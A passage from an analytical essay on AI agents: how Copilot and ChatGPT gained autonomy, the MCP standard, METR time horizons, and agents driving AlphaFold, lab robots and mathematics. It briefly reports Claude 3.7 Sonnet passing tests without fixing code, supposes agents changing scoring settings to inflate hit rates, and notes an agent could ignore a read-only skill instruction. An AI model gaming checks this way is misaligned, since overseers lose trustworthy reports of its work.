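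Since May 2025, programmers have also been able to assign a bug report to Copilot, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a temporary computer in GitHub's cloud, changes the code, runs the tests and submits a draft pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project. GitHub presented this as a way to hand off boring work. It also restricted the agent to its own branches, which are separate copies of the code. A person had to approve the agent's work before GitHub ran the project's automated build and release steps, and the programmer who had assigned the task could not approve the result.

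In four years, programmers went from approving each line of code to approving each finished change. Copilot's original model, Codex, did little besides write code, but by late 2024 users could choose among general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GitHub replaced the narrow model with broader ones that could act, rather than developing the narrow model into an agent.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, saying it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT could only reply, so users had to carry out any suggestions themselves.

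Plugins followed in March 2023. OpenAI explained in its announcement that a language model can only emit text, and that a separate process has to follow any instructions in that text. Plugins provided that process for services such as the travel site Expedia and the grocery company Instacart, and the software was now allowed to choose which service to consult and what to send it. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could retrieve web pages but couldn't submit forms, a limit the company set partly for safety.

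In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could use websites and submit forms. It controlled a web browser on OpenAI's computers, working from screenshots and clicking and typing as a person would, so it could use sites whose owners had never built a plugin. OpenAI said Operator would save people time on everyday tasks and give businesses new ways to reach customers. Users still typed their own passwords and payment details, and Operator asked for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email.

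In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a feature that reads many sources and writes a report, to make ChatGPT agent. It explained that many people had been giving Operator jobs better suited to deep research. The combined agent could also run code and, with the user's permission, read their email. Three months later OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser in which the agent can act under the user's name on sites where they are already logged in. OpenAI described Atlas as a step towards an assistant that understands its user's world.

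Fidji Simo described to Axios a further step, in which assistants run constantly in the background, anticipate what people need and make decisions for them. Such an assistant would choose some of the goals that users of Copilot and ChatGPT agent still set themselves.

Both companies gave convenience as their main reason, and both first removed approvals where mistakes would do little harm. They kept approvals for purchases, emails and changes to a project's main code. We would expect this order if firms weigh the inconvenience of a review against the loss it prevents. If they do, they will keep the remaining approvals only while those losses fall on them or their customers.

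### A standard connection

Each early plugin connected one service to one assistant. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard for connecting any assistant to any program. The program's owner writes a small piece of software called a server, which lists each available tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. An assistant that supports MCP passes this list to its model, which can then call the tools in the standard format.

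Connecting *A* assistants to *S* specialist systems takes *A* × *S* connectors without a standard, but *A* + *S* pieces of software with one. For 6 assistants and 500 specialist systems, that means 506 pieces instead of 3,000. A specialist system's owner has to write one server instead of six connectors, and assistants released later can use the same server. OpenAI and Google both announced support for MCP in the spring of 2025, so a server written for Anthropic's assistant could soon also work with its competitors' products.

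A server for a protein structure predictor could offer a single tool whose only required input is an amino acid sequence. The predictor's developer might not be involved, because anyone who can run a published model can write a server for it.

The same kind of message can request a database search or a purchase. A server can label a tool as read-only, but the MCP specification says assistants should not rely on such labels unless they come from a trusted server. It also says a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the company that builds the assistant decides whether to provide that option.

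MCP removes much of the engineering work that once gave companies a reason to leave specialist systems unconnected. Companies still have to pay for the computers that run a specialist model, and MCP doesn't make the model's answers reliable.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

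*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. A buyer who needs an 80% success rate has to accept shorter tasks. If *β* is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

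The horizon has grown quickly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The two Claude Opus figures below are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The latest figure is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which also puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

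| METR's estimate | Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about five and a half doublings. The upward trend is much more certain than the individual figures. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, uses a new set with much longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long the tasks take people are estimates.

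Independent checks support the trend more than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

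A larger problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs had still improved, from clearly below METR's bar a year earlier to borderline with Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

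The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough because the companies' tasks differ from METR's and the longer figures are extrapolations. Still, a gap that large matters to a firm deciding how much work to hand over before someone checks it. An agent that can finish a week-long programming task when it has good tests may need checking after a few minutes of ordinary office work.

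### Better scaffolds and better models

METR tests each model with a scaffold that it chooses and adjusts for that model, so its time horizons reflect progress in both models and scaffolds. Separating the two requires holding one of them fixed.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bug reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. When the model received some relevant files and had to write a fix in one attempt, it solved under 3% of them. In a loop with an ordinary command line, it solved 11%. With tools designed for a language model, such as an editor that rejected changes with faulty syntax, it solved 18%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the entire gain came from the loop and its tools.

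Some of the same researchers later released a deliberately simple scaffold of about 100 lines, whose only tool was a command line. With it, GPT-4o solved roughly a fifth of a related set of 500 bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4, released a year after GPT-4o, solved about two-thirds. The scaffold was the same, so the difference came from the models. Not all of it came from training models to act, because the newer model was also a better programmer.

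But developers also train models specifically to act. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. OpenAI used it to teach Operator's model to use buttons and menus, and to teach deep research to browse. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

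Scaffolds seem to have given older models their first large gains, and training has since made elaborate scaffolds less necessary. AutoGPT, a free program, ran GPT-4 in a loop as early as March 2023, but it often repeated itself without finishing because the model couldn't recover from its own mistakes.

### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls in a row without help and be able to change things on a computer. Twenty-four of the 30 had launched or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

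The AI Agent Index grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do, from operating the system at level 1 to only observing it at level 5. According to its website, chat agents operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while a customer designs them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. A company may therefore approve every step of a workflow while designing it, then have nobody approving the agent's actions in daily use.

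Developers publish much less about safety than about features. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of 1,350 entries (17%) across the whole Index. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Companies may have run tests they didn't publish, and only four gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. But customers can't rely on a test that nobody outside the company has seen, and a test of the model alone can miss dangers from the agent's tools and permissions.

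The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, including GitHub Copilot, so it can't show how many specialist systems have become agents. Nearly all of the 30 general agents it covers rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a specialist system connected to a few assistants could reach much of the market.

### Systems that don't write commands

Copilot and ChatGPT started with models that could already write code, which a computer can run. A model that can write code can also write a tool call. AlphaFold outputs the coordinates of a protein's atoms, which a scaffold can't execute, so if a developer put AlphaFold in the model's place in the loop, the loop would stop after one step.

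A specialist system enters the loop as a tool instead, like the structure model in the enzyme search. Research agents now use protein models this way. With longer task horizons, a general model can keep a project going for more steps and use more specialist predictions.

Some narrow systems can act without a general model. A chess engine outputs a move, and a small program such as lichess-bot can play it. A similar program could place orders for a trading model that outputs "buy" or "sell", or set an electronic pump to the dose that a medical program outputs. Giving these systems the power to act would be easier than it was with GitHub's Copilot, because a fixed program can carry out each output as it stands.

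Coding agents could also run a test within seconds and try again, an advantage that many specialist fields lack. An agent designing an enzyme can get a predicted structure quickly, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether the enzyme works. If the agent keeps changing the sequence until the predictor's confidence score is high, it may end up with a protein that does nothing useful, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests without fixing the code.

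Another difference from the specialist case is that GitHub and OpenAI controlled their own products and decided at each stage how much authority to give them. A laboratory that publishes a structure predictor doesn't decide how much authority other people give the agents they connect to it.

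## Protein models as components of research agents

In May 2026 Google, AlphaFold's developer, released software that lets a general assistant look up AlphaFold's predictions, choose what to examine next and continue without a new request. OpenAI had released similar software for its own agent in April, and independent programmers have written other tools that connect agents to AlphaFold. AlphaFold itself is still not an agent, but some of its predictions now go to software instead of to biologists.

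### What AlphaFold takes in and returns

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A user gives AlphaFold the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid. The software searches for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network calculates where the atoms go from these clues and the sequence.

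AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. The pLDDT score rates its confidence in each amino acid's local structure from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means the predicted local structure is very likely right, while a score below 50 often marks a stretch with no fixed shape. The predicted aligned error estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another.

None of this involves pursuing a goal. DeepMind trained the model to bring its predictions closer to known structures, but that training ended before anyone used it. The finished network stores nothing from earlier requests and has no way to request another sequence. It returns the same kind of answer for a toxin as for a laundry enzyme.

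AlphaFold became well known in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the predicted structure is close to the true one. AlphaFold 2, the version entered that year, had a median score of 92.4. Scientists informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

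DeepMind then ran the model on most of the proteins biologists had catalogued. With EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, it maintains a free database of the results, which covers over 200 million proteins according to Open Skill Index's *AlphaFold Database Access*. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded in 2021, reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database. Most of them never need to run AlphaFold because they can download an existing prediction, and an agent can do the same.

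### AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE

DeepMind and Isomorphic released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. It was much less accurate for complexes unlike those in its training data. This is a serious weakness in drug discovery because the most valuable targets are often unfamiliar.

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 for its own use, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts complexes of proteins and small molecules by how closely they resemble the training examples. In a test on 334 pairs of antibodies and the molecules they attach to, IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as a rival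 model, Boltz-2. A prediction counted as high-quality if it scored above 0.8 on DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how well the predicted contact between two molecules matches the real one.

The comparison with AlphaFold 3 is more informative than the one with Boltz-2, even though its ratio is smaller. No model can succeed on more than 100% of the pairs, so Boltz-2 must have succeeded on at most about 5%, and almost any good model would beat that by a large factor.

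IsoDDE also does things that AlphaFold 3 was not built to do. It predicts how strongly a small molecule will bind more accurately than chemists' standard physics simulations, and it can find places on a protein where a drug might attach from the amino acid sequence alone. This makes it broader than AlphaFold, but its predictions are all still about molecules and how they behave. Isomorphic says that drug design needs many such models working together. A person or a program then has to decide which model to run on which molecule, and what to try next based on the result.

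### How a general agent reaches AlphaFold

Google is connecting general agents to protein-structure predictions. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias, two Google executives, one of them from DeepMind, announced Science Skills, which gives an agent access to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database. It works with Antigravity, Google's platform for running agents. They wrote that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents". They reported that a Google team used Science Skills to finish in minutes an analysis that normally takes hours, and that this led to ideas about how mutations in the gene AK2 cause a rare disease. Google's *Gemini for Science* page offers 10,000 scientists free use of Antigravity's highest tier, so the company clearly wants more scientists to work with agents.

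A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job. According to Google's tutorial *Authoring Google Antigravity Skills*, the main file opens with a short description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by step-by-step instructions, examples and a list of things the agent must not do. The folder can also hold reference documents and scripts (small programs for the agent to run).

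At first the agent's model is given only a description of each skill. If one matches the user's request, the scaffold adds that skill's full instructions to the record of the task. Anthropic designed skills this way because reading the instructions for hundreds of unused tools makes a model slower, more expensive and more easily confused. Whether the agent consults AlphaFold therefore depends on how a general model interprets a few lines of English.

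Tessl's *science skills*, a listing in a public registry, reproduces Google's descriptions. The one for AlphaFold covers requests in which the user supplies an accession ID from UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins. If the user has only a name or a sequence, the agent should ask for the ID first. A short session might go like this:

1. A biologist asks which parts of TP53, a protein that suppresses tumours, have no fixed shape.
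2. The agent selects the AlphaFold skill and asks for the protein's UniProt ID.
3. The biologist types P04637.
4. The agent loads the full instructions and runs a script, which downloads the stored prediction and its confidence scores.
5. The agent reports the stretches with low scores and explains that they are probably flexible.

AlphaFold doesn't run during this session. The biologist has to intervene only once, to supply the ID. A developer could easily remove that step by telling the agent to look up the ID with another skill in Google's bundle, which translates between the names and ID numbers of genes and proteins.

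Limits written into a skill are also weaker than they appear. Google's tutorial includes a sample skill for searching a company database, with an instruction to only read data. An agent that ignored the instruction could still delete records unless the script or the database blocked the command. To check whether a database design follows company rules, the tutorial recommends a script that gives a fixed pass or fail, because a language model may approve a bad design that looks correct. Google DeepMind's *science-skills* documentation mentions one approval step, in which the agent asks before it first installs a piece of software. This step protects the user's computer but does not limit which proteins the agent examines.

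OpenAI's version is a set of plugins for its coding agent, Codex. It announced them alongside GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model open only to approved customers. Buntz (2026), a journalist, tested the AlphaFold plugin in *As OpenAI releases GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* by asking for an interactive viewer that would show any protein's predicted structure. Codex took about 11 minutes. Before writing the viewer, it chose and sent its own queries to the AlphaFold database, about TP53 and two other proteins, to see what format the answers came in.

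OpenAI also suggests using Codex to rank possible drug targets. The general model ranks them using the specialist databases as evidence, so the quality of the ranking depends on the general model's judgement even when every structure it uses is accurate.

Developers can do this without DeepMind's help. Open Skill Index lists an AlphaFold skill from the GitHub collection SciAgent-Skills, with a command that installs it for Anthropic's Claude. The skill retrieves the same public files as Google's own.

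### The search for an antimicrobial peptide

In October 2026 Google described a longer project on bacteriocins, small proteins that bacteria make to kill competitors. Some of these might work as antibiotics, and resistance should develop more slowly because they attack basic weaknesses in bacteria. Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, present a way to find and rank new antimicrobial peptides in hours.

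The researchers set the biological goal and control the strategy while the agent does the searching, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026). UniProt contains millions of proteins of unknown function, which a search by function would normally miss. ProtNLM, another narrow Google model, predicts a protein's function from its amino acid sequence, so the agent can pick out likely antimicrobial peptides from a catalogue too large for a person to read.

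The agent then retrieves structures from the AlphaFold Database and displays them in a 3D viewer, highlighting the regions that seem to matter. The researchers can also mark a region and ask about it. The agent summarises the relevant literature too. In one session, the researchers can do work that used to take days across several databases and end up with a shortlist of promising candidates. When Google announced the project, one candidate was in laboratory tests, and the researchers expect it to act against a bacterium that infects the airways.

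People make the project's most important decisions, what to look for and what to test, but they choose what to test from a shortlist generated by software. If ProtNLM assigns the wrong function to an excellent peptide, the agent will probably never show that peptide to anyone, and even careful review of the shortlist can't recover it. In an antibiotic search, this is only a missed opportunity. An omission would matter more in a search for dangers, such as a drug's possible side effects, where the missing items are the ones people most need to see.

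Less than three weeks later, Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues extended the platform to small-molecule drugs in *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (2026). The agent can search for existing compounds and propose new ones, including stiffened versions of macrocycles (large ring-shaped molecules). So within a month, Google had published examples of agents finding natural molecules and inventing artificial ones.

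### An agent in charge of the design loop

How much of such a search should people hand over? Kim, Myaskovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design*, tested this directly. The Google team wanted small proteins, called binders, that would attach to an enzyme known as FAP, which is a target for drugs. Each round of the search used several narrow models:

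- RFdiffusion proposed a shape for the binder.
- ProteinMPNN chose an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape.
- AlphaFold 3 predicted how the binder and the target would fit together.
- A formula turned AlphaFold 3's predicted aligned error into a score, and the best designs went forward.

AlphaFold 3 took most of the computing time. It pads each input up to a multiple of 256 tokens, each roughly one amino acid. A prediction took 59.3 seconds at 1,024 tokens and 6.9 seconds at 256. At those speeds, 1,000 designs take about 16 hours and 2 hours, respectively. FAP is long enough to need the 1,024-token size, so the researchers gave the models only the part of it around the intended binding site. This cut the computing time by about 88% at one site, and faster predictions make it practical to run many more.

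Kim and colleagues then compared a lead scientist working alone, the scientist working with an agent, and the agent working alone. All three had the same models, scoring rules and computing budget. They differed in who chose which part of FAP to target, how much of the surrounding protein to keep and which designs deserved more computing time. Adding the agent to the scientist's search raised the share of designs that passed the computer screen from 5.06% to 9.33% and cut computing hours by about 42%. In laboratory tests, both setups with an agent yielded more successful designs than the scientist alone. The scientist and agent together produced the most high-confidence designs per hour of computing.

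This supports part of Gwern's argument, since the purely human search did worst. But removing the scientist didn't give the most efficient search, so a firm in Google's position would have had a practical reason to keep a person involved. One target protein is not much to generalise from. The advantage of a mixed team also may not last, since in chess the human partner eventually made the results worse.

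The experiment also shows why passing a computational screen is a risky goal for an agent. In a separate test on 15 targets, the researchers measured how well the AlphaFold 3 score ranked real binders above failures. The median was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and adding two more structure models and several other measurements raised it only to 0.60. The score also depends on settings such as whether the target's multiple sequence alignment is included. Leaving it out increased the number of designs that appeared to succeed. This improved the ranking for some targets, but for a coronavirus protein it cut the ranking measure from 0.49 to 0.24. An agent that could change such settings might raise its hit rate without designing better binders. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their comparison by fixing the scoring rules for everyone.

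Longer searches also make an imperfect score less reliable because the score tends to overrate the winner more as the number of designs grows. Suppose all the designs are equally good and the score has normally distributed random errors with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring of 10 designs will be overrated by about 1.5σ on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2σ. Real designs do differ in quality, so the top one is usually still a sensible choice, but its score is less trustworthy than the structure model's accuracy on ordinary proteins would suggest.

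*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that left still more decisions to the agent. Claude chose which specialist design and structure models to install and run, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

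### From the computer to the laboratory bench

Laboratory results can correct a misleading score, and Google has begun to let agents act on those results. *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, published by Google Research in October 2026, describes agents that design molecules, have robots test them and use the measurements to plan another round. It reports molecules that bind very tightly to cancer targets.

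The agents control the laboratory through a system called VERID. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes its digital twin, a continuously updated software model of the equipment that records where the robot arms are, what each container holds and how much liquid is left. Every set of commands must work in simulation before the robots receive it. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, an article from China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the checks look for practical problems, such as a needle that would hit something or draw up air. A command can pass every check and still be part of a pointless or dangerous experiment, so the simulation does not replace a scientist's review.

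*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes experiments in which Google's agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that attach to a particular molecule. The experiments targeted two proteins, thrombin and myoglobin, over three rounds with about 1,000 candidates in each. Aptamers cost only $1 to $3 each to test, and a round takes one to two weeks.

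For myoglobin, the agents at first pursued a folded shape that attached very strongly. Specificity, which measures whether a molecule attaches to its intended target and not to other things, then fell from 75.0% to 19.1% in the second round, because the new molecules stuck to other things too. After control tests exposed the mistake, the agents worked out what had gone wrong and changed their design rules, and specificity recovered to 72.4% in the next round. This is impressive, since correcting a failed strategy is harder than proposing more molecules. But the agents needed the right measurement to do it. If the laboratory had tested only for strong attachment, the second round would have looked like a success.

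The study found laboratory data much more valuable than the existing computer scores. That strengthens the case for letting agents run experiments, because an agent limited to a structure predictor would miss the most useful information. It also gives some practical support to Gwern's claim that acting improves the answers, which was mostly about speed when people could run the experiments. Still, the gain came from the measurements, and the agents would have learned the same thing if a technician had run the tests by hand.

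### What passes from people to software

As in the enzyme search, a structure model doesn't change when an agent uses it. The agent takes over choosing which inputs to run and how many, and does some of the interpretation of the outputs.

The projects differ in how much of this they hand over:

| Use of the models | People choose | Software chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold from a web page | The sequence, the number of queries and the use of each answer | Nothing beyond the prediction |
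| Google's peptide search | The biological goal, the strategy and what to test | Which records to retrieve and which candidates to shortlist |
| Kim and colleagues' fully autonomous search | The target protein, scoring rules and computing budget | The binding site, how much of the target to model and which designs to improve |
| Google's aptamer experiments | The target proteins and the budget for each round | The designs, and how to change them after each round of results |

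The four rows do not differ in whether the structure models stayed narrow. Knowing whether they did is useful, but it gives no assurance about the whole system. To judge the whole system, a regulator or customer has to examine the general model, its permissions and its rule for determining when the work is finished.

Isomorphic Labs also combines specialist models with agents. When it announced in November that it had raised $5 billion, the company said it combines IsoDDE's models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company didn't explain which decisions the agents make, but its announcement indicates that a company with some of the best specialist models in the field, and plenty of money to improve them, also considers agents worth building.

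### The work that people still do

Google calls its autonomous laboratory a research prototype. According to 张, scientists still review the sequences, check the experimental plans and supervise the robots. PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, is building similar checkpoints into ARCADIA, a platform for agents and laboratory robots, so that a scientist confirms an agent's actions or conclusions before work continues. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have shown that a model can design and revise experiments for a robotic laboratory. The full loop of designing, running and revising experiments is therefore possible, but it runs in a few well-equipped laboratories on problems that suit it.

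Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the evidence for the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". Each biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik proposes that scientists should still decide which experiments to pursue, while the AI continually compares hypotheses with the results.

Agents also haven't taken over the longest part of drug development. In November 2026, Isomorphic's own drug candidates were still in preclinical work, the stage before the first tests in people. A molecule that attaches to its target may be toxic, or may break down before it reaches the right tissue. Finding out takes animal studies and clinical trials, which last years and need regulators' approval.

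Laboratory work is so slow that having a person check the plan for each round adds little delay. But a scientist who spent one minute checking each of 1,000 candidate molecules would need almost 17 hours per round, so a laboratory has a much stronger incentive to leave the individual designs to the agent and have people approve only the plan.

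## When a general model replaces the specialist

Google's research agents still depend on AlphaFold because the general model they are built on looks up protein structures instead of predicting them. In mathematics, by contrast, Google DeepMind needed two purpose-built systems to reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024, but reached gold a year later with a general model.

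### Two specialists at the 2024 Olympiad

The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof for the other five.

The original AlphaGeometry, described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), combined a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules to derive every fact it can from the problem. Hard problems often need an extra point that isn't in the problem statement, and there are infinitely many to choose from. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a point and the engine tries again. For example, if the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the model suggests D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, and the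 engine can finish the proof.

Few geometry proofs exist in a form that computers can read, so the researchers generated 100 million theorems and proofs from random diagrams and trained the language model on them. On 30 past IMO problems, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 when GPT-4, a general model, suggested the points, 18 with rules written by people, and 25 with AlphaGeometry's own model. GPT-4 alone solved none.

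Later work suggests that the trained model mattered less than this comparison implies. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents a system that solved 25 of the same 30 problems by adding points at random, and 28 by choosing them with simple rules.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the computer-checked language Lean. A network reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. In training, the system loses one point per step, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into parts that need 3 and 5 more steps, the score for those parts is −5 rather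 than −8, because only the longest part counts. This encourages the system to divide a problem into equally hard pieces.

People had written far too few problems in Lean to train such a system, so the researchers used a version of Gemini, Google's general model, to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into 80 million formal ones. Bad translations did little harm, because the system could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for one day).

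For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem and trains on them before trying the original again. This solves more problems but takes far more computing. On past IMO problems other than geometry, the system solved 33.2% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem and 58.3% with 500 days, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

At the 2024 contest, experts first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, taking two to three days on each, while human contestants get nine hours for all six. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds for the geometry problem, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*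 (2024). The two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, and failed on both combinatorics problems.

### General models take over

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), DeepMind used a version of Gemini with Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators gave it 35 points, a gold-medal score, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI hadn't entered the competition and ran its own evaluation on the problems.

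Luong and Lockhart say that their team gave Gemini extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some tips on approaching IMO problems, so Google's entry is better described as a general model with some specialist preparation. Adding that preparation was still far easier than building a second AlphaProof would have been, and nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, whom Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said that his team had not relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

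In July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaohongshu announced that its general model had achieved a perfect Olympiad score under official judging, a result that seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

Research-level mathematics followed quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems written by professional mathematicians that can take experts weeks to solve. When Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, published *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score was 13%, by GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The revised version has 43 problems, but the two public ones don't count towards the main score (systems-analysis.ru), so Astra apparently solved 40 out of 41.

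OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the earlier version, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen (55%) than on those it had (25%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but memorised answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern.

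These problems have known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, using 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. On a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). That score is low for a benchmark but remarkable for open problems. The models had to write their solutions in Lean, so the test still uses the checker that AlphaProof relied on, though not AlphaProof itself.

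DeepMind has kept AlphaProof as an optional part of a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus (May 2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proof steps in Lean and receives the checker's error messages. The system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. A chart that 故渊 (2026) reproduces in *谷歌 AI 框架 AlphaProof Nexus 攻克 2 道悬置 56 年数学难题* compares the cost and success rate of four versions, including a basic agent with and without AlphaProof. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) notes that the basic agent, which only alternates between the general model and the checker, also solved all nine. None of the nine therefore required the specialist, although solving problems already known to be within reach is easier than picking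 them out of 353.

### Chess, weather and proteins

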